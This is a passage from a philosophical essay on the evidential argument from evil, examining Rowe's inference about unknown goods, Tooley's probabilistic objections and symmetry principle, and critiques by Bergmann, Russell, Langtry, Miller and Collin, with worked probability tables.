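The top of each fraction after the first cancels the bottom of the one before it. So the probability that all of the next m goods lack J is:

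(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With 20 known goods, the results are as follows.

| Number of unknown goods | Probability that none of them has property J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The probability of Q nearly equals the share of all goods that we know of. If we know of 20 goods out of 40, the probability is about one half, and if we know of 20 out of 1,020, it is about 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of Q when there are 1,000 unknown goods, we would need to know of about 19,000 goods without property J.

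This also means that Rowe cannot strengthen his inference just by counting goods more finely. If we count the pleasure of music and the pleasure of food as separate goods, and divide other goods in the same way, the number of known goods might rise from 20 to 200. The probability that the next good lacks J would then rise to more than 99 per cent. But if the unknown goods are divided in the same way, 1,000 of them become 10,000, and the probability that none of them has J is still about 2 per cent.

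Tooley reaches a more general result using logical probability, a measure of how strongly one statement supports another. He argues that when a generalisation is accidental, meaning no law lies behind it, the probability that it holds without exception approaches zero as the number of possible cases grows. This is true however many cases we have already observed.

### What the calculation assumes

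A uniform prior, which treats every proportion as equally likely at the start, is unfavourable to Rowe. It treats the possibility that half of all goods have property J as no less likely than the possibility that almost none do. But J is a very demanding property, and most goods have no connection with either the fawn's death or the girl's, so it is reasonable to expect in advance that few goods have J.

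Suppose that each unknown good has a one in 100,000 chance of having J, independently of the others. If there are 1,000 unknown goods, the probability that none has J is about 99 per cent, so Q looks very likely. If there are a million, the probability falls to less than one in 20,000. So even someone who thinks that justifying goods are extremely rare needs some idea of how many unknown goods there are before inferring Q. The figure of one in 100,000 also needs support from outside the sample, because a sample of 20 known goods would probably include none with J even if one good in 100 had it.

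Laplace's rule also assumes that known and unknown goods are exchangeable. Before we find out which goods have property J, a good that people know of must be just as likely to have J as one they don't. Cards in a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because the top card is no more likely to be an ace than the bottom one. According to ST1, we have no good reason to assume this about goods. Without this assumption, Rowe cannot support the 51 per cent and 2 per cent figures, or the 95 per cent figure for the next good.

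Tooley's objection therefore grants Rowe much more than Bergmann's does. Rowe may say of any particular unknown good that it is unlikely to have property J, and he goes wrong only when he says this of all of them together. Tooley's objection is also harder to dismiss as excessive skepticism, because it still allows ordinary predictions, such as the gardener's expectation that the next hot pepper will flower late.

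### Generalisations that a law supports

Tooley makes an exception for laws of nature. Without it, his argument would imply that nobody could have good reason to believe that all iron is denser than water, because there is so much iron in the universe. On his view, a law is a relation between properties themselves, not just a regularity, and it explains why things with one property also have another. Even a small body of evidence can make such a law very probable, and if the law holds, so does every instance of it, however many there are.

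We can add the exception to the earlier calculation. Suppose that before considering any goods, we think there is a 10 per cent chance that some law prevents all goods from having property J. We divide the remaining 90 per cent evenly among the possible proportions, as before. If there is such a law, all 20 goods we examine will lack J. If there isn't, the chance that all 20 will lack J is only 1 in 21. So finding 20 goods without J should raise the probability of the law from 10 per cent to 70 per cent. Q is then at least 70 per cent likely, whether there are 20 unknown goods or 20 million. If we had started with a 1 per cent chance of a law, its probability would rise to about 18 per cent.

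Much therefore depends on whether Q could be true because of a law, and Tooley thinks it plausibly could not. For some evils, a strict moral principle might serve as a law. For example, if nothing could ever make it right to stand by during the murder of a child, then no good has property J in the case of the girl in Flint. But few people believe that nothing could ever make it right to let a fawn die in a forest fire.

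Rowe's own defence of P also makes it look unlikely that a single law explains why known goods fail to justify God, because he gave two different reasons for their failure. Iron sinks for the same reason everywhere, but if known goods fail for different reasons, their failures look more like separate facts and give us less reason to expect every other good to fail too.

Q could still be probable without a law if there were very few unknown goods. With 20 known goods and only five unknown ones, Laplace's rule gives Q a probability of 81 per cent. Tooley is inclined to think that one could argue that few morally relevant properties remain unknown. But he expects any such argument to rely on very controversial claims about the nature of morality, and he does not consider it a promising way to defend Rowe.

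## Does the history of moral discovery show how much we are missing?

Tooley had earlier given a different argument, based on history, that little of value remains unknown. In *The Argument from Evil* (1991), he claimed that people have found almost no new basic good-making property in thousands of years. A good-making property is a feature that makes whatever has it good, and it is basic if its value doesn't depend on some further feature. Being rich is not basic, because it is good only for what people can do with the money, but being pleasant may well be basic.

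Aristotle wrote about pleasure, friendship, honour, knowledge and virtue in the fourth century BCE, and a philosopher listing basic goods today would probably start with much the same ones. Many people have thought about the matter since and added little, which would be surprising if many basic goods remained undiscovered. Tooley concluded that there are probably few left to find.

The 1991 paper also used a premise like Rowe's about which evils a perfect being would prevent. Langtry holds in *Rightmaking and Wrongmaking Properties* that this premise faces decisive objections. The historical argument doesn't depend on the premise, so someone who rejects it can still ask why the list of basic goods has stayed so short.

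### The net and the sea

Bergmann replies that the record shows what people are likely to discover, not what exists. A story by the astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrates the difference. A scientist who studies fish casts a net with a two-inch mesh, examines everything he catches, and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

Suppose he also keeps a list of species. His first hauls add dozens of names, later hauls add one or two, and then a whole year goes by without a new one. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next fish will belong to a new species is roughly the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of fish caught. If the scientist has caught 10,000 fish and only two species have appeared just once, the chance is about 2 in 10,000. He therefore has excellent reason to expect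 nothing new from his net, but the figure would be the same if the sea contained thousands of species small enough to slip through it.

Chemistry once went through a long period with few discoveries of new elements. In 1600, people knew roughly a dozen of the substances that chemists now count as elements, most of them since antiquity. Anyone who concluded from this slow growth that few elements remained would have been badly wrong, since 118 are now known. The list grew because chemists found new ways of separating and examining substances. Moral philosophers still rely mainly on feeling, imagination and argument, as Aristotle did, so their lack of new discoveries is weak evidence of what a mind with other abilities would notice.

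Still, the record gives Tooley some support. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely at the start: few basic goods are unknown, many are unknown but people could find them, or many are unknown and people could never find them. Suppose also that if many were within reach, the chance of finding almost none in thousands of years would be 1 per cent. On either of the other possibilities, we would expect to find almost none.

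| Possibility | Before considering history | After considering history |
|---|---|---|
| Few unknown goods | 33% | 50% |
| Many, within human reach | 33% | less than 1% |
| Many, beyond human reach | 33% | 50% |

The chance that many goods are unknown has fallen from two-thirds to one half, so the record favours Tooley a little. But the odds between few unknown goods and many unreachable ones haven't changed, and further centuries of fruitless reflection wouldn't change them. Bergmann would refuse to supply the starting probabilities. He needs only the claim that this kind of evidence can't separate the two remaining possibilities.

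### The search for a blue crow

Russell argues that a thorough search can justify believing that something isn't there. If people have looked long and hard for blue crows and never found one, they may reasonably believe that none exist. People have also looked long and hard for a good that would justify God in permitting the murder in Flint, so Russell asks why they shouldn't conclude that there is none.

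Bergmann accepts the conclusion about crows because the search meets two conditions. The searchers would detect a blue crow if they came across one, and they have looked in a representative sample of the places where one might be. Europeans who believed that all swans were white met only the first condition. They could easily tell a black swan from a white one, but until a Dutch expedition came across black swans in western Australia in 1697, they had been looking on continents where black swans did not live.

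Moral reflection seems to detect goods well in many cases. Someone who hears music for the first time doesn't need an argument to see that there is something good in it. But people can also fail to see the value of something they are considering, much as a birdwatcher who saw only in black and white could look straight at a blue crow and take it for an ordinary one. Rowe's definition of a known good allows for this, since someone could have a perfectly clear idea of a good and still not recognise that it is good. Other goods might consist in kinds of experience that no human being can have, and people would then fail even to conceive of them clearly.

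Philosophers in Greece, India and China compiled their lists of goods with little or no contact, and the lists overlap a great deal. This is good evidence that the familiar goods are not just the preferences of one culture. But all these philosophers had human bodies and senses, and few lived much beyond eighty, so their lists could all omit the same goods. Their agreement supports the conclusion that people have found most of the goods that a human life makes available, which is a much weaker claim than Q.

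In *The Problem of Evil and Replies to Some Important Responses* (2018), Russell questions whether a search has to meet such conditions. He discusses the rule behind Wykstra's flea example, that failing to see something gives us reason to believe it isn't there if, and only if, we have reason to think we would have seen it if it were there. Russell accepts the "if" and rejects the "only if". We see no sign that we live in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*, and we have no reason to think we would see a sign if we did. We can still reasonably believe that we don't, because an ordinary world best explains what we see. Likewise, when someone looks round a restaurant for Pierre and doesn't find him, the best explanation is that he isn't there, not that he is sitting at a table in disguise.

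Russell is right that we sometimes believe in an absence because it best explains our evidence, but it is less clear that this reasoning helps with goods. The ordinary world explains an enormous amount of experience in detail, while the claim that no justifying good exists explains only why people have failed to find one. The rival claim, that such a good lies beyond human understanding, explains the failure equally well. Russell has to say that this rival is as far-fetched as Pierre's disguise. A good necessarily linked to five days of a fawn's agony would certainly be strange, but we already had reason to believe in the limits of human understanding, so we are not inventing them to explain a failed search. The best explanation therefore depends on how likely we thought unreachable goods were in the first place, as it did in the table above.

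### What have people actually discovered?

The case for Tooley assumes that the history of moral discovery contains almost no new basic goods. Many readers will think of the abolition of slavery as a seeming counterexample, because slaveholding societies were terribly wrong about something and their descendants realized it.

Opponents of slavery discovered that race gives nobody a reason to deny freedom to someone else. People already knew that freedom was good, and many slaveholders wrote eloquently about the value of their own. Metcalf (2022), in *Underestimating the Problem of Evil*, calls features like race "morally arbitrary", meaning that they don't justify unequal treatment, and argues that people have repeatedly underestimated how many features are arbitrary. According to Metcalf, sustained arguments against slavery in general appeared only in the middle of the eighteenth century,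 and philosophical feminism gathered strength in the same century. The academic movement for animal rights began in earnest in the 1970s, although Jeremy Bentham had anticipated it in 1789. In all these cases, reformers applied a value that people already recognised to beings who had been left out.

Other changes were in how much weight people gave to values they already recognized. Charity is an ancient virtue, but few philosophers before the utilitarians thought that people had strong obligations to give up things of real value to them to help strangers. Metcalf credits Peter Singer and Peter Unger with an unusually demanding version of that view. Philosophers also came to give less weight to the authority of monarchs, and many turned against the death penalty from the eighteenth century.

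A few goods may be new in a stronger sense, such as privacy, individual autonomy and the existence of wild nature for its own sake. A defender of Tooley can try to explain privacy as a means to dignity and friendship, and autonomy as a form of freedom. These explanations are open to dispute, and there is no agreed test for which goods are basic. But even if all three are new and basic, that is only a few in three thousand years, and Tooley said only that there were almost none.

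Extending a familiar value can still matter to Rowe's argument. If some beings have interests that nobody has thought to count, a harm might produce a large benefit for them that nobody notices, even though the benefit is of a familiar kind. A theist who explained the fawn's death this way would still have to say why an all-powerful being could not have benefited those beings without the fire.

### Are we making a terrible mistake now?

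Past societies were often confident that they had made no moral mistakes. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. His "Inductive Worry" argument is that almost every society has been guilty of such wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is too. The Romans, for example, owned slaves and crucified people, yet congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams grants that some generation may be the first to get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and ours did not.

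This is a generalisation from a sample, like the step from P to Q, but it is much more modest, because it draws a conclusion only about the next society and would still hold if there were several exceptions. We also have reason to think that our society resembles the others, since the things that misled them, such as self-interest and habit, have not gone away.

Williams's "Disjunctive Worry" doesn't depend on history. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 separate questions, that our society is not making a catastrophic mistake. If the questions are independent, the chance that we are right on all of them is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46 per cent. But Williams notes that some of the mistakes exclude each other, since we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. The chance of avoiding all 15 mistakes would be only 25 per cent if no two could occur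 together, and could be as high as 95 per cent if they all tended to occur together or not at all. Williams thinks 46 per cent overstates our chances, because a full list would be much longer and some of the risks on it would be greater than 5 per cent.

But very few of the mistakes he lists would involve overlooking a basic good or evil. Most are about who has moral standing, what treatment harms people, how strong our obligations are, how to balance one person's claims against another's, and what we owe to future generations. One of his examples is the killing of a hundred million pigs each year in the United States. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing varies with consciousness, then killing them is comparable to killing a million people. Anyone can follow this reasoning without learning a new value. We don't know how conscious pigs are or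 how much their consciousness counts.

Williams does mention catastrophes that nobody has thought of yet. In his example, each human brain might contain a subordinate consciousness in one hemisphere that takes orders from the dominant one in the other. If so, the United States would have some 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody had ever tried to relieve. Even then, we would have discovered only that these beings exist, since we already know that boredom and slavery are bad.

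So a defender of Tooley can accept both of Williams's worries. People may well be making enormous moral mistakes while knowing nearly all the basic goods and evils. When people have corrected such mistakes, they have usually appealed to goods they already recognised, which is some evidence that human values are adequate for finding human errors.

The record therefore bears mainly on ST4, the thesis about the true size of goods and evils. Intelligent people looked at slavery, a complex state of affairs, and saw far less evil in it than there was. The record gives much less support to ST2, because the evils they overlooked were of familiar kinds, such as pain, captivity and humiliation. It offers little direct support for ST1, because there are few cases of anyone finding a basic good that earlier people had missed. But it weakens the claim that moral reflection can reliably detect goods, because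 people who can fail to see the worth of a slave's freedom might miss other goods too.

Metcalf thinks the history of moral discovery counts against God's existence rather than in favor of skeptical theism. He argues that people have, over time, discovered stronger reasons to protect the vulnerable and become less willing to excuse those in authority. If we have regularly underestimated such reasons, God's reasons for preventing suffering are probably stronger than most philosophers suppose, and God would need a correspondingly greater justification for allowing it. Metcalf adds that the most influential English-speaking philosophers are probably among the best-off tenth of humanity, and that their familiarity with comfortable lives leads them to underestimate how bad the world is. If he is right, ST4 is true of many philosophers, and their error leads them to underestimate the problem of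 evil.

Self-interest explains the direction of past mistakes, and this limits the argument. Slaveholders, husbands and meat-eaters all benefited from the practices they defended, so it isn't surprising that they undervalued their victims' interests. Nobody benefits in that way from a fawn's death in a remote forest, so there is no obvious reason for our mistakes about it to lean the same way. Moral change also hasn't all gone in one direction. Many societies once condemned lending at interest and sex between men as grave wrongs, and have since decided they were mistaken. Metcalf's trend is real where one group had power over another, but it is weaker evidence about goods that nobody has had a motive to overlook.

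### Does value depend on us?

An objection to Williams raises again the question that Tooley thought so difficult. On the forum LessWrong, under a post also titled *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a commenter grants that people a century from now may judge our society guilty of one. But the commenter denies that their judgement would be the true standard, saying there is "no one true reference frame". Williams says he is writing for moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. He acknowledges that rejecting realism would be a way out of his argument.

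Tooley came to think his conclusion would need controversial claims. These belong to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes as controversial the more ambitious claim that some existing moral theory is both correct and complete. With such a theory, we could survey every morally relevant property and perhaps prove that nothing justifies the fawn's death. But moral theorists disagree about whether anyone could have one.

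Realists think that the number of goods doesn't depend on how many of them people can recognise. Evolution gave human beings the ability to notice what mattered to their survival and their life together, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that included everything of value. Realists therefore have reason to take seriously the possibility that there are many unknown goods, though they don't have to believe that there are. A realist who is also a hedonist, for example, thinks that pleasure is the only basic good, and if that is right, people discovered the complete list long ago.

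Other philosophers think that things are valuable because of the attitudes that beings like us take towards them. In Eddington's story, an onlooker suggests that the sea may hold smaller fish, and the scientist replies that what his net can't catch isn't fish. He is wrong about fish, but on this view a similar claim about value is true. If no human could care about a state of affairs, however well informed they were, it would not be good, and so we would not be missing a good by failing to recognize it.

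Even if value depends on what people care about, some goods might be unknown. Many who hold this view say that value depends on what people would care about if they knew all the facts and had tried every kind of life, which nobody has done. The more such an ideal person would differ from actual people, the more unknown goods there could be. If the attitudes of other minds count too, a being with very different concerns might create goods that we would never have thought of. Tooley's historical argument is therefore strongest for those who tie value closely to actual human attitudes, who need it least. Realists have the most reason to want such an argument, but they can't assume that people are able to find every good.

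## Do unknown goods and unknown evils cancel out?

Tooley later developed an argument that doesn't depend on how many goods remain unknown. He presented it in *Knowledge of God* (2008), a book-length debate with Alvin Plantinga, and again in *Inductive Logic and the Probability that God Exists* (2012). He reasons that if there may be goods beyond human understanding, there may also be evils beyond it. An unknown good might justify God in permitting the fawn's death, but an unknown evil might make permitting it even worse than it looks. Tooley holds that neither is more likely before we have any evidence, and concludes that an act that looks wrong probably is wrong.

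Tooley's argument requires only the claim that our ignorance doesn't favour unknown goods over unknown evils, or the reverse. It doesn't treat known goods as a sample, so it is compatible with both ST1 and ST2, however unfamiliar the unknown goods and evils may be.

### The symmetry principle

Tooley states the argument in terms of acts. A rightmaking property is a feature of an act that counts morally in its favour, such as keeping a promise, and a wrongmaking property is one that counts against it, such as causing pain. Each has a weight, and an act is wrong overall if its wrongmaking properties together outweigh its rightmaking ones. Allowing something one could prevent is also an act. Tooley's 1991 argument was about good and bad states of affairs, but he came to think that such arguments need a further, often disputed premise to show that if an event is bad, it is wrong to allow it.

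Tooley's symmetry principle, quoted by Collin (2018) in *What the argument from evil should, but cannot, be*, is that an unknown rightmaking property with a weight in any given range is exactly as likely to exist as an unknown wrongmaking property with a weight in that range. Tooley's grounds are that, before any evidence, wrongmaking properties are no less likely to exist than rightmaking ones, neither kind is likely to be heavier, and neither is more likely to apply to the act in question.

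Tooley's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with two unknown properties of equal weight, a rightmaking property R and a wrongmaking property W. Suppose that allowing a child's murder has a known weight of -100, and that R has a weight of +150 and W a weight of -150. The act might have both R and W, only one of them, or neither.

| Unknown properties of the act | Total weight | Result |
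|---|---|---|
| Neither | -100 | As wrong as it looks |
| R only | +50 | Permissible |
| W only | -250 | Worse than it looks |
| Both | -100 | As wrong as it looks |

The act is still wrong in three of the four combinations. If R weighed less than 100, the act would be wrong in all four.

Three combinations out of four need not mean a probability of 75 per cent, because the combinations may not be equally likely. But suppose the act is as likely to have R as to have W, and the two are independent. Then the chance that it has R without W is at most 25 per cent, when R and W each have a chance of 50 per cent. If each has a chance of 10 per cent, the chance of R without W is 9 per cent.

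The same reasoning applies to any number of unknown properties. We can add their weights together and call the total the hidden balance. The murder in the example is right overall only if the hidden balance is above +100. By the symmetry principle, this is exactly as likely as a hidden balance below -100, which would make the act more than twice as bad as it looks. These two possibilities exclude each other, so neither can have a probability above one half. If there is also some chance that the hidden balance lies between -100 and +100, the act is more likely wrong than right.

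How much more likely the act is to be wrong than right depends on how large the hidden properties probably are, which we can't learn from the principle. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the balance of hidden properties is above +100, and so an equal chance that it is below -100, the act is 80 per cent likely to be wrong. If hidden properties are probably enormous, the two chances might be 49 per cent each, and the act would be only 51 per cent likely to be wrong.

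So unknown goods and evils cancel out only on average. If the hidden balance averages zero, our best estimate of the act's total weight remains -100, however large the hidden properties are. But if they are huge, we could be barely more than 50% confident that the act is wrong. A skeptical theist who thinks we know a tiny part of what matters could accept the symmetry principle and give up very little of their view.

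### From one act to many

Tooley gets a stronger conclusion by considering many acts together. If God exists, every evil that God has permitted must have been right to permit, and a single exception would be enough to show that God does not exist. Suppose that n acts look wrong and that there are k unknown morally significant properties. Tooley's theorem is that the probability that none of the acts is wrong must be less than:

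(k / (k + 1)) × (1 / (n + 1))

With one act and one unknown property, this is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. With nine acts and four unknown properties, it is 4/5 × 1/10, or 0.08.

We can read the first fraction as the chance that at least one of the k unknown properties is rightmaking, if every number from zero to k is equally likely. It is zero when there are no unknown properties, as it should be, because an act that looked wrong would then be wrong. The second fraction is the chance that unknown properties keep all n acts from being wrong, if the number of acts they keep from being wrong is equally likely to be anything from zero to n. The true probability is lower than the product because Tooley makes assumptions that favour the theist, such as that any unknown balance in an act's favour is large enough to keep it from being wrong.

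The first fraction gets closer to 1 as k grows, so the limit on the probability can never be higher than 1/(n + 1). (The encyclopedia's statement of this simpler result begins with "k events", a misprint for n.)

If nine acts each had an independent chance of one half of being right, the chance that all nine were right would be 1 in 512. The limit of 1/(n + 1) is much higher, at 1 in 10, because Tooley uses an inductive logic borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

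Suppose there are three acts, and hidden merits may or may not rescue each of them. There are eight possible lists of results, which Carnap calls state descriptions. If each list were equally likely, the chance that all three acts were rescued would be 1 in 8. Carnap instead groups the lists by how many acts are rescued. This gives four groups, for none, one, two and three rescued acts. He calls the groups structure descriptions and gives each the same probability, so the chance that all three acts are rescued is 1 in 4.

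Carnap weighted the groups equally so that people could learn from experience. If all eight lists were equally likely, finding that the first two acts were right would leave the chance that the third is right at 1/2. Under Carnap's weighting, as under Laplace's rule, that chance rises to 3/4, so the acts are not independent. The chance that all three are right is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, where the second and third factors assume that the earlier acts were right.

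The limit still becomes extremely small when n is large, and Tooley thinks n is very large. Collin notes that Tooley counts even ageing and death among the evils that seem wrong to permit. If about 100 billion people have been born, their deaths alone would limit the probability that God exists to roughly 1 in 100 billion.

### What counts as a separate case?

Tooley's main example is the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which he says killed about 60,000 people. If we count the earthquake as one event, his theorem implies that the probability that it was right to permit it is at most one half. If we count each death in the same earthquake separately, the probability that it was right to permit all of them is at most 1 in 60,001.

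Collin reports Richard Otte's objection that it is implausible to treat the possible justifications for different events as independent. Carnap's logic connects the cases, but only weakly. If we discovered that God was right to permit one death in Lisbon, the probability that he was right to permit the next would rise only from one half to two thirds. Yet if there was a good reason to let an earthquake destroy a street, that reason probably covered everyone who lived there. Simek cites Joshua Seachris and Linda Zagzebski, who similarly suggest that one justification could apply to many similar evils.

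Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a single hidden reason justifies God in permitting every evil. The probability that all evils are justified is then at least 5 per cent, however many evils there are. The symmetry principle allows this as long as we give the same chance to a single hidden reason that makes all of them worse.

Tooley made a similar exception in his reply to Rowe, accepting that a generalisation about countless cases can be probable if a law lies behind it. He also concedes in the encyclopedia that anyone who believes in laws of nature should spread the starting probabilities over possible laws, and that nobody has yet worked out such a logic in detail. His conclusion about a single act does not depend on this, but without a way to take common reasons into account, we have little reason to believe the figure of 1 in 100 billion.

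Miller (2019), in *What's wrong with Tooley's argument from evil?*, tests Carnap's logic on a world in which nothing looks bad. People there know of 1,000 good events, and they know that six morally relevant properties are unknown to them. An event can have or lack each property, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The people also know that only one of these combinations would make a good event bad overall. Carnap's logic still gives a probability of only 63/1,063, or about 6 per cent, that none of the events is bad. So people who have never seen anything bad would have to be 94 per cent confident that God does not exist.

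Miller blames this absurd result on Carnap's logic, but other methods do no better. If each of a thousand events had an independent 1 in 64 chance of being bad, the probability that none was bad would be less than one in a million. The result comes from assuming that each combination is equally likely and requiring all thousand events to avoid the bad one. Tooley's argument about our world relies on a similar requirement, so a large part of its force comes from the number of evils and not from how bad they are.

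### Can we add up moral properties?

In *Rightmaking and Wrongmaking Properties, Evil, and Theism*, Langtry doubts that moral properties can be counted and added in the way Tooley needs. Stealing 30 dollars entails stealing more than 10. If both are wrongmaking properties, adding their weights counts part of the wrong twice. But leaving out every property that entails another would exclude most of the properties Tooley uses. Helping a hundred people may also be worth less than a hundred times as much as helping one.

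Tooley's symmetry principle rests on a broader principle, that any two members of a family of mutually exclusive properties are equally likely before any evidence. Even before we add properties together, this broader principle gives different probabilities depending on how we list them. If an act we know nothing about must be either "wrong" or "not wrong", the chance that it is wrong is one half. If the options are "wrong", "optional" and "required", the chance is one third. Tooley can avoid the conflict by counting only genuine properties and denying that "not wrong" is one. According to Langtry, Tooley does rule out negative properties and those formed with "or", but doesn't give a full account of which moral properties remain.

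Without such an account, there might be infinitely many unknown properties. For example, some relation unknown to us might be wrong to bring about between oneself and one other person, worse with two people, and worse still with three. Each number of people would then give another wrongmaking property, and the formula in Tooley's 2008 book would divide infinity by infinity. The later formula approaches 1/(n + 1) as k grows, so Tooley could probably avoid this problem by using that limit.

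For his most original objection, Langtry imagines an event that instantly kills all 51,000 people in existence. A being called Alia could have prevented it, but a second event, which she could not have prevented, would have killed everyone a microsecond later. She has made no promises to these people, and they don't suffer. Her choice has a property that Tooley considers very seriously wrongmaking, not preventing more than 50,000 deaths, and Langtry stipulates that it has no rightmaking properties. Yet it doesn't seem wrong. The second event removes the reason she would otherwise have had to save people, without giving her a reason to let them die.

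A hidden fact can therefore excuse an act without being a hidden merit, and the symmetry principle doesn't cover such facts. Tooley could extend it by saying that a hidden fact is as likely to make a known wrong worse as to remove it. In another of Langtry's cases, Alia has solemnly promised to prevent such deaths, and her choice is wrong. The extension seems reasonable for acts we know nothing more about, but it is a further assumption that Tooley would need to defend separately.

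Tooley's general reply to doubts about Carnap, according to Langtry, is that philosophers who prefer another inductive logic can restate the argument in their own terms, and those who doubt there is an objectively correct one can use their personal probabilities. This seems right for a single act, because the argument requires only that the hidden balance be as likely to favour the act by any given amount as to count against it by that amount. The reply is less convincing for n acts, because the answer then depends on how closely the method connects the acts.

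### Acts chosen for their hidden merits

Miller thinks the argument contains a more serious mistake. Soldiers in a trench might have excellent evidence that their commander is good and competent. Running into the open looks suicidal, so they expect the commander not to order it. If the commander does order it, they shouldn't judge the order only by how it looked beforehand, because the fact that this commander gave it is some evidence that it serves a purpose they cannot see.

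Similarly, before the Lisbon earthquake, people might have thought that it would probably be wrong for God to permit such an event. Afterwards, they knew that either God does not exist or God had a reason to permit it. Anyone who already had strong evidence for God's existence should then have found it more likely that there was such a reason. Miller adds that if Tooley could ignore that evidence, one trivial evil, such as a dropped ice cream with no known benefit, would make God's existence improbable however strong the case for it had been.

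Tooley's calculation gives the chance that all apparently wrong acts are right, assuming that hidden properties are distributed among them more or less at random. Collin makes the related charge that this assumes that God does not exist. Theists believe that God permits only evils that are right to permit, so on their view God has already filtered out the others and the distribution is not random.

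Collin compares this to neglecting a base rate, which is how common something is before we look at the evidence in a particular case. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a disease that always turns the tongue blue, and 5 per cent of healthy people also get a blue tongue. Among 100,000 people, one ill person and about 5,000 healthy people have a blue tongue, so a patient with a blue tongue has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being ill. If doctors have eradicated the disease, the chance is zero. Similarly, if God exists, every case in which he seems wrong to permit something is a false alarm.

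The third ground for the symmetry principle, that hidden properties of either kind are equally likely to apply to a given act, therefore holds only for acts that nobody has chosen for their hidden merits. But Collin goes further, saying that anyone undecided about God must also remain undecided about whether an act that looks wrong probably is wrong. That doesn't follow, because a person can take both possibilities into account.

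Imagine 1,000 possible acts that all look wrong to us, 200 of which are right because of merits we cannot see. A discerning agent does half of the right acts and none of the wrong ones. An undiscerning agent, who ignores hidden merits, does half of all 1,000. We choose one act at random and then watch a stranger do it. A discerning agent had a 10 per cent chance of doing that act, and an undiscerning one had a 50 per cent chance. Our conclusion should depend on how likely we already thought the stranger was to be discerning.

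| Chance the stranger is discerning, before the act | The same chance, after the act | Chance the act was right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 22% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 99% | 95% | 96% |

The original figure of 20 per cent for right acts would apply only if we were certain that the stranger was undiscerning. Otherwise, the stranger's doing the act makes it more likely that the act was right, but it also makes it less likely that the stranger is discerning. In Collin's own example, a blue tongue likewise raises the chance of disease, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, so an estimate of that chance should use both the base rate and the symptom.

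The table assumes that an undiscerning agent does such things fairly often. If that agent did only 10 per cent of the acts on the list, both agents would be equally likely to do the act we chose, and we couldn't tell from seeing it done which agent we were watching. Miller therefore says Tooley has to show that evils such as the earthquake are more likely without God than with God. The symmetry principle can't show this by itself.

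Tooley's book contains part of a reply. He says that the argument makes God's existence extremely unlikely unless there is positive evidence for it or people can justifiably believe in God without evidence. Langtry doubts that a conclusion with this condition is very significant. He points out that if we considered only the known moral features of permitting the earthquake, it would also be more likely than not that kangaroos did not exist at the time. The condition does, however, allow for a base rate.

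Tooley could then argue that the base rate is low. In his encyclopedia entry, he suggests that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being seems no more likely to exist than one that is perfectly evil or perfectly indifferent. If the three are equally likely and at most one of them can exist, the probability of the good one is at most one third. Langtry reports that in 1991 Tooley also argued that most traditional arguments for God give very little support to the belief that God is good. The argument that the universe must have a cause, for example, does not show that the cause is good. If Tooley is right on both points, the top rows of the table are closer to our situation than the bottom one. Someone who already had strong evidence of God's goodness would be nearer the bottom row.

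Tooley also denies that having God's permission is itself a rightmaking property. If a perfectly good God permitted the earthquake, some rightmaking property must have justified it, but saying that God permitted it doesn't identify that property. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Collin, because God's permission can still be evidence that such a property exists. Similarly, a careful doctor's prescription may give a patient an excellent reason to think a drug is suitable, even if the patient doesn't know why it is.

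### Even odds, or no odds at all?

Plantinga rejects the symmetry principle at an earlier stage. In *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, Climenhaga quotes him as saying that the right attitude to the probabilities in Tooley's argument is "abstention, withholding belief". Otte agrees that it is reasonable to withhold judgement. Miller reports that Otte also appeals to the theory that evil is a privation, a lack of good. If so, unknown evils may not mirror unknown goods. Miller replies that the theory doesn't show which would be more common or weightier, so it gives us no reason to depart from even odds.

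This reply assumes that anyone with no reason to favour either side should give each a probability of one half. The alternative is an imprecise probability, a range of values none of which is best. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. I might say the same of a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but it would also be reasonable to say only that its chance is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

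The choice matters more when the unknown properties may be large. Suppose the murder example has a hidden balance of either +150 or -150. At even odds, the average total is -100, as before. If the chance of the favourable balance is anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, the average total ranges from -190 to -10, so permitting the murder still looks wrong on average. If the hidden balance is +1,000 or -1,000, the same range of chances gives average totals from -700 to +500, and we could no longer say whether the act was better or worse than neutral on average.

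Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the distant effects of ordinary acts. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we cannot foresee most of the consequences of what we do, because even small acts can change which people are born for centuries afterwards. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences might reply that the unforeseeable benefits and harms cancel out, but Lenman did not think this could be justified by assigning equal probabilities to things we know nothing about.

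Hilary Greaves defended the reply for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). If I help a stranger across the road, I may change when some child is conceived, and that child may become a tyrant. But refusing to help might just as easily lead to the birth of a tyrant. We have no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, so even odds are reasonable. Greaves thinks other cases are harder because there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing deaths from malaria, for example, may increase a country's population or lead parents to have fewer children, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good.

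Tooley's principle is most convincing in cases like helping the stranger. If all we know is that somebody might allow a child to die, we have no more reason to expect a hidden merit in the act than a hidden fault. But if we learn that the agent probably sees much more than we do and is probably good, we have a reason to expect a hidden merit. We may have no clear way to weigh that reason against the act's apparent wrongness, which makes the situation more like the malaria case. The table above avoids this difficulty only because it gives exact figures for the agent's character and habits.

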